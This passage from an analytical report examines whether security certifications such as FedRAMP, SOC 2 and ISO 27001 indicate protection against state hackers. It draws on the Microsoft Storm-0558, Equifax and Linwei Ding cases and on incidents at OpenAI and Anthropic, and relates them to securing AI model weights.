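According to ProPublica, the attackers broke into Government Community Cloud (GCC), the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC* lists the service's FedRAMP level as High, though it may have been lower in 2023. The stolen emails were the kind of federal data that FedRAMP exists to protect, so the breach was within the program's scope. It is unclear whether an assessor had examined the consumer system that the key came from. A boundary around the government service could easily have excluded that system, because nobody expected a consumer key to open a government mailbox.

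The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, then stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for old keys, so a key it had planned to retire in March 2021 still worked two years later. Its systems also did not detect tokens that they had not issued. The hackers were skilled, but any of several ordinary fixes would have blocked the attack or limited the damage.

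Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. Its staff had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the attackers had a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company publicly blamed a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realized it hadn't found a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

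Microsoft suspects, but has no direct evidence, that this intrusion is connected to an earlier one. In 2021 the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the laptop before the purchase. If the two intrusions are connected, the group may have held the key for about two years before anyone noticed. An AI developer that buys a start-up takes on a similar risk, and its latest audit may not cover the start-up's laptops.

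Microsoft learned of the theft only because the hackers used the key against a customer that was monitoring for intrusions. If a state stole model weights and ran them on its own computers, the developer would get no such warning.

### Missing rules or careless auditors

About two weeks after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, Senator Ron Wyden (2023) asked for an investigation into why the external audits required for FedRAMP had not caught Microsoft's negligence. He argued that federal guidelines already called for replacing keys more often, so auditors should have objected to a key from 2016. The board focused more on the rules, finding that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". It did not evaluate Microsoft's assessors, so Wyden's question remains unanswered.

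If careless auditors missed the weakness, a FedRAMP authorization based on a stricter assessor's work would be better evidence of security. But even an excellent assessor could approve a service with the same weakness if the rules were incomplete.

The board's comparison of cloud companies suggests that FedRAMP's rules were incomplete. In 2009, hackers attacked Google and dozens of other companies in a campaign that Google has linked to Storm-0558. Google then rebuilt its identity system. Where possible, it now records each token it issues and checks later logins against that record. Amazon's cloud gives each user separate keys and derives narrower ones from them to sign individual requests. Microsoft had not made comparable changes to its older consumer system. All three companies sell FedRAMP-authorized services, so the authorization had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for this weakness,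 and an agency comparing authorizations would not have learned which companies had dealt with the threat.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorizations, especially for widely used services, and convene government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases. It also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to check every year which of the recommended defenses the major cloud companies use, publish the results, and name any company that refuses to answer. These results would be more useful to outsiders than another certification level because they would show which specific defenses each company uses.

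The breach also put pressure on FedRAMP. ProPublica reports that the White House's chief information security officer asked the program for a briefing. Its interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that FedRAMP would take the political blame if hackers broke into any service it had authorized. A few months later he ended the GCC High review. Microsoft says it stands by all of its FedRAMP authorizations and its adherence to the process.

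### Equifax

Equifax collects financial records on hundreds of millions of people. In a brochure with a 2017 copyright notice, it advertised an ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type 2 reports, certification under the payment card standard, and certification of several core systems under FISMA, the federal information security law. Donofrio (2017), who worked for the assessment firm Schellman, listed the same four credentials in *Days of Our Stolen Identity* and wondered how a company with all of them "could be so negligent".

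In March 2017 the Apache Foundation published a fix for a serious flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many organizations use to build websites. *Data Breach at Equifax* (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017) describes what followed at Equifax. On March 9 the company's security team emailed a warning to about 430 employees. Company policy required them to install critical fixes within 48 hours, but nobody updated the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Equifax then scanned its systems for the flaw twice and missed it. Hackers had already found it on March 10. They began copying personal data on May 13 and continued until late July, when they had data on more than 145 million Americans.

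In 2020 the US Justice Department charged four members of China's People's Liberation Army with the Equifax theft. China denied involvement, and no court has tried them. A Senate investigation found that people with basic computer skills could have exploited the flaw behind the breach by following published instructions, so the breach is better evidence about Equifax's baseline controls than about the defenses needed to stop a state attacker.

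It isn't clear whether any of the certificates covered the dispute website. But the ISO certifier, EY CertifyPoint, had approved Equifax's processes for updating software and detecting hackers, according to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a summary of a MarketWatch article. The certifier, which also certifies Google, was a subsidiary of Equifax's financial auditor. Equifax has since said it "regained" all its payment card, ISO, SOC and FISMA certifications, which implies it had lost more than the ISO certificate.

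The brochure also listed firewalls for web applications and barriers between parts of the network, but both were missing where Equifax needed them. Kabanov and Madnick (2020), in *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, found that no such firewall protected the dispute website. The hackers moved from the site to other databases, using login details that Equifax had stored unencrypted. Equifax may well have had both measures elsewhere, in which case the brochure was accurate but misleading.

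Other assessments made before the breach were much less favorable. BitSight, a security ratings company, gave Equifax an F for application security and a D for software patching. In April 2017 another firm, Cyence, put the chance of a breach within a year at 50% and ranked Equifax's security second to last among 23 financial companies. A former employee told reporters that a 2016 Deloitte audit had found "a careless approach to patching systems". The ratings were more informative than the certificates in this case, but many companies that suffered no breach may also have received poor ratings.

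### Source code and trade secrets

State hackers broke into Microsoft again months after the email breach. In late November 2023, Russian hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that lacked two-factor login. Microsoft noticed them on January 12, 2024. They had reached what the Cyber Safety Review Board calls "highly-sensitive Microsoft corporate email accounts", and in March Microsoft announced that they had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The US government says the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

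Microsoft's FedRAMP authorizations covered cloud services for agencies and probably didn't cover an old test account. METR's SOC 2 auditor likewise excluded non-production accounts. Source code is more like model weights than emails are, because it belongs to the company rather than its customers.

Linwei Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centers, and his job gave him access to confidential files about the chips and systems that Google uses to train its models. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from those files into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors argued that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but there is no public evidence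 that an intelligence service recruited him.

Google held a valid ISO 27001 certificate the whole time Ding was taking files, but the public can't tell whether the certificate covered those files. Coverage might have made no difference, because Google had deliberately given him access to them.

Ding's method would need major changes to work for model weights, because nobody can move terabytes through a notes application. But the design documents he took are also valuable to a competitor, and they are small enough for someone to copy out of a company unnoticed.

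### Incidents at AI developers

In early 2023 an outsider got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The intruder read details about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's leaders told employees that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from a newspaper report in July 2024. It is unclear which audits OpenAI had completed by early 2023, so the breach is not evidence for or against any particular credential.

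In November 2025, within the period that OpenAI's SOC 2 reports cover, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze visits to its developer website, and exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. OpenAI said that the attacker had not entered its own systems or obtained prompts, passwords or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Neither company attributed the attack to a state. An auditor could give a clean opinion on OpenAI's own controls even if a supplier lost OpenAI customers' details.

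Anthropic accidentally leaked material twice in March 2026, and attributed both leaks to human error. It left draft announcements, including one about an unreleased model, in a publicly accessible data store, and days later it published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April it investigated a report that unauthorized people had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected organizations, through a supplier's systems. Anthropic doesn't date its compliance credentials, so outsiders can't tell which ones it held when these events happened.

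The companies have not reported the theft of any model weights in these incidents, and no public evidence links any of the incidents to a state. The incidents are mostly evidence about ordinary enterprise security. The accidental leaks are modest evidence against Anthropic's release procedures. The Mixpanel breach is weaker evidence against OpenAI, which had given the supplier only limited data. Using a restricted model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

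### Whether logging and response shortened the breaches

A defender of certification could reply that no credential is a guarantee against every attack. SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP all lead companies to keep logs and plan for incidents, and without those measures the same breaches might have lasted longer or remained secret.

The Microsoft case only partly supports this argument. The State Department detected the hackers on June 15, 2023, about a month after they began reading mail. Its analysts had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log that records access to individual mailboxes. That log came only with a more expensive license. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) says that the agencies knew of no other logs that would have revealed the activity.

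FedRAMP authorization therefore did not give every customer the log it needed. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was a victim, but the department could not itself inspect the earlier activity because it had not paid for the log in advance. The board recommended that FedRAMP strengthen its logging rules and make providers supply such logs at no extra cost.

Microsoft responded fairly quickly after the State Department alerted it. It canceled the key within about two weeks and saw the hackers turn to phishing to try to regain access. Practiced incident response probably helped, but a company of Microsoft's size would have had an incident team even without a certificate.

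Equifax had the necessary monitoring, but it was not working. A device that inspected encrypted traffic from the dispute website depended on a digital certificate that had expired in November 2016, according to Kabanov and Madnick. When staff renewed the certificate on July 29, 2017, they immediately saw suspicious traffic to an address in China. They blocked the address and took the website offline the next day. A working device might have cut the theft from 11 weeks to days. The defenders are right that monitoring is valuable, but outsiders could not tell from the company's compliance certifications that this device had not been working for months.

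Investigators used Google's records to reconstruct what Ding had uploaded, but only after he had finished. Late detection is especially harmful when model weights are stolen, because a developer can't disable a copy on someone else's computers the way Microsoft could cancel a stolen key.

### How much a case can prove

In the 2023 email intrusion, state hackers took protected data from a FedRAMP-authorized service. This one well-documented breach is enough to show that FedRAMP authorization does not guarantee security against state attackers.

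A handful of breaches can't show how often certifications and authorizations fail. Nobody publishes a list of the state attacks that companies' controls stopped, and the companies may not know about them. Nearly all large companies are certified, so most large companies that are breached will be too, whether or not certification helps.

Suppose 95% of large companies hold a credential. If it has no effect on the risk of a breach, the chance that four randomly chosen victims all hold it is about 81%. If it halves the risk, the chance is still about 67%. Four certified victims would therefore be only weak evidence that the credential is useless. Counting the four main cases here gives even weaker evidence, because they were chosen partly for the victims' credentials rather than at random.

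The public record is also incomplete. OpenAI's forum intrusion stayed secret for more than a year. The details of the Microsoft case came from a board with access to the company and to US intelligence agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed that board's members in January 2025. A comparable theft from an AI developer might never receive such a thorough public investigation.
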